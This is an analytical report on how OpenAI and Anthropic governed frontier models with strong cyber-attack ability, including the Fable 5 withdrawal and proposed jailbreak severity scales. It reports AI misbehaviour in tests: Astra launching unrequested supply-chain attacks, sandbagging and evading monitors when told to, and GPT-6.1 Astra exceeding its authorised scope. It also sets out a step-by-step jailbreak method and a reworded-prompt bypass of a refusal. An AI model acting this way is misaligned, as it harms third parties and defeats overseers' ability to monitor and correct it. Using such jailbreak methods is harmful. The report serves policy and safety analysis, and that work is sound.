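| High | Automate whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Secure the model to the High standard, add safeguards against misuse before release, and add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
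| Critical | Find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems with no human help, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Halt further development until it has defined safeguards and security good enough for this level |

The difference between the High and Critical levels is not entirely clear. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI describes a High model as one that could develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or give real help with stealthy break-ins at companies and industrial sites. A Critical model does something similar to "many" systems without help, but the definition does not give a number. The safeguards for High only have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard that a forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls "super vague".

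OpenAI sets some test scores in advance, called indicative thresholds, which suggest that a model may have reached a level. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Neither level requires OpenAI to keep a model off the market. Once the company judges the safeguards sufficient, it can release even a Critical model. It promises that if it later finds reasonable evidence that the safeguards are not working, it will check the evidence and review the safeguards, but it doesn't say what result would make it withdraw the model.

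### From February to September

OpenAI first treated a model as High capability in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes this as a precaution. OpenAI had already been planning "as though each new model could reach" that level.

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in the unreleased Astra. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

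These measures took staff time and computing power. By 18 August a significant number of jobs were still waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models used to produce their answers.

The rule for Critical models requires a halt, but saying that one "cannot rule out" that a model is Critical is not yet a finding that it is. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes delays to parts of Astra's development, with smaller-scale work continuing under tighter controls. On 1 September, the company announced the formal finding and said in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted its largest paused training run four days earlier.

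The *Preparedness Framework* also said OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical. On 18 August the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *Path to Astra* gives two general aims: to stop attackers from using the model for serious exploits, and to detect and contain harmful actions the model takes by itself. It does not give a measurable standard that the next Critical model would have to meet. The lack of a standard weakens the halt considerably, because a company that defines "good enough" while preparing a launch can choose a definition that allows the launch.

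### How good the evidence was

OpenAI bases this finding largely on two long experiments. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experts gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating system, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts supervised for safety but offered no ideas.

Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine.

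The benchmark scores are weaker evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, into attacks. But OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw the testers supplied and exploited a different one it recalled from memory instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two zero-day flaws it found during the test.

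Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that attackers could use the model to do real damage, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

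Since the Critical definition is about hardened targets, this casts some doubt on OpenAI's finding. The setups may explain part of the difference, because Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet, while OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access. OpenAI's result also counts for more in one respect, because a single working attack on the public version of a well-protected browser proves that the ability exists, even if attacks on other targets fail. Still, the definition requires many targets, and OpenAI's result covers two, a browser and an operating system.

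### Release with the strongest functions held back

OpenAI planned Astra's safeguards around three kinds of catastrophe: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a breach of the international financial system that causes billions of dollars in losses. It first gave a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber functions. It then planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems.

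The restriction greatly affects what a user can do with Astra. Defenders often write a proof-of-concept exploit, a harmless attack that shows whether a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks without Daybreak Blue access and 92% with it. Finding, analysing and patching flaws is more purely defensive work. Astra could do this with either kind of access, and Daybreak Blue raised its completion rate to 100%. Approved defenders still face limits. With Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of advanced cyber work.

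This is close to the differential access that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommended. It works only if the safeguards hold, since a jailbreak could give an ordinary user the functions that OpenAI has blocked. OpenAI warned that its checks might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but tasks in software connected through the API stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

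### AISI's simulated attacks

A model with these skills could also attack targets nobody asked it to attack. On 28 September, AISI published a test of this danger using supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder reaches many victims through one break-in by tampering with software they install.

AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

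OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. The company built traps based on the Hugging Face attack. In these traps, a model working on the hardest ExploitGym tasks could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and OpenAI reported that Astra never did. The cyber safeguards were inactive in these tests too, so the missing classifiers do not explain why AISI got a different result.

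OpenAI's training may have removed the behaviour in situations like the Hugging Face attack without removing it elsewhere. On 9 September the company revised its system card to clarify how the trap test related to Astra's training, and added that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. Part of the rise may also come from skill, since a more capable model will complete more attacks even if it attempts them no more often. The two AISI percentages alone do not separate the effect of ability from that of willingness.

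Customers get a version of Astra with classifiers and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it. AISI tested a version without these protections, so its figures are a reason to repeat the simulation with them on. If the monitor stopped 99 of every 100 such attacks, about 0.3% of similar runs would still contain an attack that it missed. OpenAI found that Astra reveals less incriminating information in its written reasoning than Sol does, and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to carry out sabotage.

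### GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI released Astra even though it had reached the highest level of cyber capability, but held back its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the model's behaviour. OpenAI shelved the planned October release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

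The different treatment makes sense. If a model does what its users tell it, a developer can reduce the danger by choosing the users and blocking certain requests. These measures help much less with a model that exceeds its instructions, because it may do so while working for an approved defender on a legitimate task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before public release. A model can pass the first review and fail the second.

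Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). OpenAI also started with a limited set of organisations, but it planned to open Astra to paying customers within days and relied on blocking functions after that. A longer period with few users gives a developer time to find faults before many people depend on the model. It will not reveal every fault, because selected organisations are less likely than the public to try strange or malicious uses.

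### How the setup changes the score

These levels and scores describe a model in a particular setup. After release, a model can become more capable through fine-tuning (retraining on new examples) or more time to work on a task, as well as through the new tools and software that O'Brien and colleagues warned about. OpenAI therefore treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model could do in real use.

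Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark varied widely with the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. On 3 September ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model keeps in view during a long task. OpenAI's launch page gives the score as 99%.

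If a developer had set a threshold of 80% on this test, the same model would have scored below it with one harness and above it with the other. The size of the gap does not carry over to cybersecurity, because a feature that helps a model remember a long puzzle may help less with a task it can finish quickly, though attacks on well-protected systems are also long tasks.

AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview simulated networks to break into, and the model did better as its computing budget rose to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), performance was still improving at that point. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so extra time might help less against a company that is watching. Extra time also mattered in OpenAI's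 browser experiment on a single target, where the experts would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after 24 hours.

Refusals can hide ability as well. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. The model answered 63% correctly, below the company's threshold of 80%. It had declined to answer many of the questions fully, and when OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90%. Someone who removed the refusals by fine-tuning would get a score between 63% and 90%, possibly above the threshold.

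However, removing refusals does not always matter. On a task that involved predicting which coronaviruses can enter cells, Astra scored 0.42 and a version trained to be helpful without refusing scored 0.45, both far below the threshold of 0.75, because the model lacked the ability to do the task.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. This is not evidence that Astra would sandbag unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably, so a low score from such a model is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

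### When to test a released model again

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI retests an existing model if the company significantly changes how it offers the model, for instance by allowing fine-tuning, publishing the weights or adding major features. It also retests a model after an update that brings an unexpectedly large gain. The company promises to watch for new ways of drawing out a model's ability and to reassess its tests "as needed", but it does not set a regular interval for retesting a released model.

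These rules work best for changes that OpenAI makes itself. A fuller list would include events outside its control.

| Event | What a retest could find | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed period passes | Gradual gains from better outside software that nobody reported | Misses a jump that comes the day after a test |
| The model gets new tools or becomes part of a new product | Abilities that appear when it can reach more systems or work for longer | The developer may not know what customers have built |
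| Somebody publishes a better elicitation method (a way of drawing out a model's full ability) | A higher score from the same model | Somebody has to decide how large an improvement justifies a full test |
| A user gets a surprising result | Abilities that the testers did not think to look for | Attackers keep their results to themselves |

Within weeks of releasing Astra, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that run on the model, and added an appendix about them to the system card on 29 September. OpenAI's experts had given Astra a total of 41 hours to attack the browser. An always-on agent could spend much longer on one goal, which is a good reason to repeat the long experiments with dots and their safeguards.

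The August PHP flaws provide an example of a surprising result. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, helped researchers exploit a weakness that human experts had been unable to exploit. Human experts guided the work, so it does not prove Critical ability, which requires a model to act alone, but it does justify testing Sol on the same kind of problem without them.

A retest also needs tasks that are hard enough to show an improvement. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried, so that benchmark no longer can. For the same reason, OpenAI has retired two tests that it used for the High level. A developer could run the old and new setups on the same set of recently discovered flaws. A higher score with the new setup would then reflect the tools or software, not an easier test.

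### Acting on "cannot rule out"

OpenAI announced the finding 25 days after it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. If it had waited for the finding before tightening controls, it would have used Astra internally under weaker controls for most of August, only weeks after other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face.

Capability tests also tend to underestimate models, because testers run out of time or fail to find the best setup. A developer should therefore worry that a model scoring just under a threshold may be above it. Some scores are too high, as Astra's was on ExploitBench, but acting early on an unreleased model doesn't interrupt any customer's service.

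The main objection is that no test can prove that a model lacks an ability, so "cannot rule out", taken literally, would apply to every capable model indefinitely. A precaution can also outlast the evidence for it. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology because it exceeded the thresholds on three of four tests, although two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. The company accepts that laboratory studies with people might eventually change the conclusion, but the restrictions stay until someone runs them.

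A false alarm also does more harm after release. Restricting Astra's cyber functions for everyone would take them away from the defenders in Daybreak Blue, who may need them most when attackers are getting similar tools elsewhere.

OpenAI does not apply "cannot rule out" literally. Astra stayed below the thresholds on all four current tests for Critical biological ability, so the company does not treat it as Critical in that field, even though low scores cannot exclude the possibility. This suggests a more practical rule, that a developer should act on "cannot rule out" once a score passes a threshold set beforehand. Such thresholds are rough. OpenAI based the one for the coronavirus task on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said it was difficult to set. If harsher measures need stronger evidence, passing a rough threshold is enough to justify limiting a model's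 riskiest functions while testing continues. Withdrawing the whole model should require evidence closer to that of the browser attack, which the experts watched the model carry out.

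## A model withdrawn by government order: Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model three days after its release. The government acted on a report of a jailbreak that Anthropic and many outside security experts considered far too minor to justify a withdrawal.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same model, which Anthropic rates as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than every other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added safety classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could have given anyone the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for a few trusted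 defenders.

### From release to return

The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The times given for 12 June come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's statement that day. All times are US Eastern.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| By 12 June | A report by Amazon researchers of a way around Fable 5's safeguards reaches the US government |
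| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

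Amazon reportedly told Anthropic about the jailbreak first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to US officials, though ITPro says his concerns were about frontier models in general.

The government and Anthropic describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. The source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call about a "national security threat", with no details given. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In both accounts, the government asked for a withdrawal before issuing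 any order, but the accounts differ on how much Anthropic knew when it kept the model running.

The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The law firm Steptoe explains that once the government puts a technology under export control, giving a foreigner access to it counts as an export to that person's home country, even if the person is in California. The order did not require a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the order was the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

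A restriction on some users works only if the developer can identify them. Anthropic knew which organisations used Mythos 5, so the government could restore access to it for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. Fable 5's users had to wait until the government lifted the controls entirely.

Shutting the model down also took longer than the 90 minutes that officials had reportedly demanded. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute, and the replies stopped at 9.59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the order arrived.

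### What Amazon's researchers had found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic sent her a copy. She said Anthropic was not paying her. In the passages Willison quotes, she says researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code" and, through a manual process of several steps, turned the answers into scripts that test the repairs.

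Moussouris thought this showed the model working as intended, because defenders need to find a bug, fix it and check the fix. Anthropic adds in *Redeploying Fable 5* that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Both descriptions may fit the same output, since a script that checks a fix often has to try the original attack.

Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do what Fable 5 had done. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in the report. Every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 barely reduced what attackers could do.

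These results do not fully answer the government's concern. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so officials had reason to ask whether the same technique would uncover flaws that only Mythos could find. A test on easy flaws cannot answer that, because weaker models will match Fable 5 on those whether or not the technique works on hard ones. Anthropic wrote that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it published no results for the same prompt on harder code.

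Anthropic's account also became less dismissive. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, mentioned a few minor, previously known flaws but not the exploit, and called the episode a misunderstanding. On 30 June the company called the technique a bypass and a "borderline case", but still said it involved only routine defensive work.

### Who supported the order

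The government had some support from both parties. Steptoe reports that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning". Sacks said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. A Fox Business headline, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, gives the harsher official view of the company.

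Most of the security experts who spoke publicly took Anthropic's side. CyberScoop reported that dozens of them, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". A group led by Alex Stamos argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders when no real risk justified it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the blanket restriction "highly questionable". These experts know how attackers work, but many also use such models in their jobs and wanted them back.

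Some critics doubted the government's motives. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Senator Mark Warner cited the administration's hostility toward Anthropic and asked whether objective security concerns were behind the order. This history shows why a government should publish its reasons for ordering a withdrawal, since outsiders cannot otherwise tell a security decision from a political one. It doesn't show that the order was a pretext, especially as the warning came from Amazon.

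In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked, although he thought there had been no jailbreak and the dispute was stupid. In his view, the White House must be able to demand a withdrawal for a good reason, and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency.

The evidence favours Anthropic on the technical question, but thezvi has a point that it should have complied first and argued later. The model was three days old and customers could go back to Opus 4.8, so a voluntary pause of a day or two would have done little harm. But if a developer gives in to every unexplained phone call from the government, the government decides when its products are withdrawn. A deadline for the government to show its evidence, after which the model could return, would have protected both sides.

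### Why a jailbreak alone is a poor trigger

Anthropic argued that nobody could release a frontier model if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall. The record supports this argument. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security writer Schneier (2026) noted how quickly people got past Fable 5's restrictions. According to CNAS, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours of testing the model, and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

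A universal jailbreak is more serious because the same added text works on many forbidden requests. Anthropic said nobody had found one for Fable 5. AISI found one for GPT-5.5 in April after six hours, and the model was still publicly available in June.

Such attacks became easier to find in February 2026, when AISI developed a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Attackers normally learn little from a refusal, because it doesn't tell them how close they came. The method gets around this in steps:

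1. The attacker takes a large batch of harmful prompts, all of which the model refuses.
2. Random distortions to the text let some of them through. The share that gets through serves as a score.
3. The attacker adds a piece of attack text and keeps revising it to raise the score, while gradually removing the distortions.
4. At the end the prompts read normally, and the attack text alone gets them past the safeguards.

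The attacker needs only the model's replies, so keeping the weights secret offers no protection. Better safeguards do help. In January, Anthropic reported that testers found no universal jailbreak of its latest defences in 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, although they did find narrower ones.

Guardrails may also have a mathematical limit. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. A withdrawal decision depends on how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find and how much damage they allow, which the proof does not cover. A trigger that fires whenever somebody finds a jailbreak would eventually fire for every model, so it has to depend on how bad the jailbreak is.

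### How a safety margin works

Anthropic's classifiers sort cyber requests by how much they help attackers compared with defenders. A follow-up post by Anthropic describes four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
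| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

No classifier can separate these categories perfectly. If Anthropic put the line where harm begins, a small error would let a harmful request through. It therefore sets the line before that point, which also blocks some requests that are probably fine. This gap is the safety margin. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It accepted more false alarms so that it could offer the model's other abilities to the public.

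Because of the margin, someone who gets past the classifier may only reach answers that are harmless anyway. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and classifies all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 as minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one kind of dangerous answer, while a universal jailbreak gets a whole class of them.

This makes it hard for an outsider to judge a report like Amazon's. The researchers saw the model refuse a request and then do much the same work when they reworded it, which looks like a failed safeguard. But only the developer knows whether it blocked the behaviour because it considered it dangerous or just to leave room for error. Anthropic published its detailed list of categories after the dispute, but the list might have been more useful before the launch.

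### What changed before the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and says it stops that technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the rate as 99.9%, which is higher than Anthropic's post supports. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

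The figure covers only one technique, and even with that technique, repetition could help an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 69 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Anthropic replies that the rare answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which should make dozens of near-identical requests easier to notice.

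Resilient Cyber writes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, verified the 99% figure. Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong in CAISI's view, the repair did more to settle the dispute than to make a weak product safe.

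The repair also made Fable 5 worse at ordinary work. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Resilient Cyber article describes using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks, triggering a classifier and getting Opus 4.8 instead. Moussouris objected to "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while the bugs remain in the software. She had argued earlier that nobody could remove the ability described in Amazon's report without making the model worse at fixing bugs, and the extra false alarms partly support her argument.

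Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Officials will get earlier access to the safeguards on these models too, and Anthropic will assign technical staff to help test both. It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards for independent testing. It also promised research teams and computing power for joint work, and support for a voluntary industry-wide standard.

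Earlier access is unlikely to prevent a similar dispute by itself, because the US government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic's promise to report jailbreaks "quickly" would help more, since officials could hear about a problem from the developer, along with its analysis. However, Anthropic set no deadline for these reports, and none of its commitments specifies when it would withdraw a model.

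The government also did not set a clear condition for the model's return, so other developers could not learn from this case what they would have to fix. Sacks asked for a patch. But a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios, in a passage Willison quotes, that the return might depend on a change of attitude after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". When the controls ended, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, but he named no test that it had passed. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

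### What the suspension cost customers

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, which probably counts everyone who could have used it. Few of them can have come to rely on it in three days, so its withdrawal probably caused less disruption than withdrawing a long-established model like GPT-4o would have.

Customers could also switch to Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect. But the switch was not always automatic. Willison's script received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8. A business whose software requested Fable 5 by name would have had to change the software that Friday night, unless it had already been written to try another model after an error.

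Steptoe saw the main problem as continuity, because a team that has built its work around one model can lose it without warning and without knowing for how long. The firm advised against letting anything critical depend on a single tool or model. It also pointed out that a rule based on nationality might force a global company to decide which staff can use which tools according to their citizenship. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal checks on the nationality of AI users.

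Defenders in Project Glasswing found the loss harder to replace, because they had received Mythos 5 for work that weaker models could not do. They had no access for two weeks, and only some regained it on 26 June. Moussouris wanted the government to restore their access because defence improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them sooner. The hardest part of the order to defend is the withdrawal of Mythos 5 from organisations that Anthropic had already vetted, because Amazon's report concerned Fable 5's safeguards, which Mythos 5 did not have.

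Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would have to consider the risk that the government could turn its models off again. That risk gives a developer a commercial reason to agree on rules for withdrawal in advance.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to rate jailbreaks. The five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

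The level depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other public models. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and an expert has to pick out the useful parts.
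- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or kinds of attack the technique works on. It scores 0 if the technique works on only one vulnerability.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

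A person rating a jailbreak first scores capability gain. If the score is 0, the rater stops there and assigns CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise, the rater adds the four scores to get a provisional level.

The person can then raise that level but cannot lower it. Anthropic says they may raise it because the jailbreak revealed a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely deployed software, cannot be fixed soon, or could combine with other known weaknesses. This rule corrects a weakness of adding scores. A narrow, difficult and secret technique can get a low total even if the one thing it produces is extremely dangerous.

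The rule also stops a developer from arguing a bad result down after the calculation, but it offers less protection during the calculation. A developer that wants a low level can argue for a zero on capability gain, and the other three scores then don't count. Someone independent should check that score in particular.

In two examples reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a standard database attack of the kind common in tutorials as CJS-0.

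### Log4Shell then and now

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, logging software used in a huge number of programs. It let attackers run their own code on vulnerable servers and became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses it to show how the same model output can get different ratings.

Suppose that in December 2021 someone had jailbroken a model and used it to find Log4Shell, which no other tool could find. The capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have had a way into servers around the world that nobody knew to close. The person rating the jailbreak would then have assigned the other three scores, and could have raised the level further because the software was important.

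If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same answer, the capability gain is 0 and the rating is CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell. The model did the same thing in both cases, but other available tools had improved.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) likewise says that fixed cyber thresholds are difficult to set because a capability that is advanced today may become commonplace defensive practice later. A moving baseline suits withdrawal decisions because removing one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

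It also creates a problem when developers race each other. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can claim that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing to what the other's model makes possible. Both jailbreaks would then score 0, although attackers have gained a great deal since the week before. One remedy would be to compare each model with the tools that existed before either release.

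The draft doesn't say how often to repeat a rating. A jailbreak rated CJS-3 in June may warrant only CJS-1 by December, once weaker models have caught up. The rule against lowering a level should not prevent this change, as long as the developer recalculates the rating from new evidence and doesn't simply overrule the old one.

### One response, for the worst case

In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic sets out a response only for the most severe class of jailbreak. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is actively using to devastate power grids or banking systems. Once Anthropic confirms the severity, it will immediately begin deploying "preliminary mitigations". It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

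Levels 1 to 3 have no stated response. Even for the top level, Anthropic doesn't say whether the mitigations would include withdrawing the model, or how long confirmation may take. The trigger in the example also comes very late. O'Brien and colleagues wanted their pathogen trigger to apply when someone designed a harmless biological agent, before anybody was hurt. A jailbreak that could shut down a power grid should get the strongest response before someone uses it.

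Resilient Cyber compares the CJS scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. Many organisations used CVSS scores to decide what to repair first, although the scores do not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine matters. The US government stopped basing its repair deadlines on them. The CJS scale could mislead in the same way, because it rates a technique without considering where the model is running. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent with control of a company's live systems.

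The article also argues that AI developers should not own a scale that rates their own products. It suggests moving the scale to OWASP, a software security non-profit that is building a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The article's author helped found that scoring project, so he is not neutral, but the conflict of interest he describes is real. In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft.

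0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out a score from 0 to 10 for a programme that rewards people who report AI flaws, and gives 40% of the weight to the share of vendors and models on which a technique works. A technique that works on every vendor's models therefore scores higher on 0DIN's scale, whereas Anthropic's scale lowers the score when the same abilities are widely available. 0DIN's approach helps to decide which techniques the industry should address first, and Anthropic's is better for deciding whether one model adds to the danger.

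### The CNAS proposal

CNAS published its proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. The proposal also uses four axes, three of which overlap with Anthropic's.

| What it measures | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request the technique works on | Breadth | Universality |
| How many people can get or reproduce it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
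| Effort needed to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
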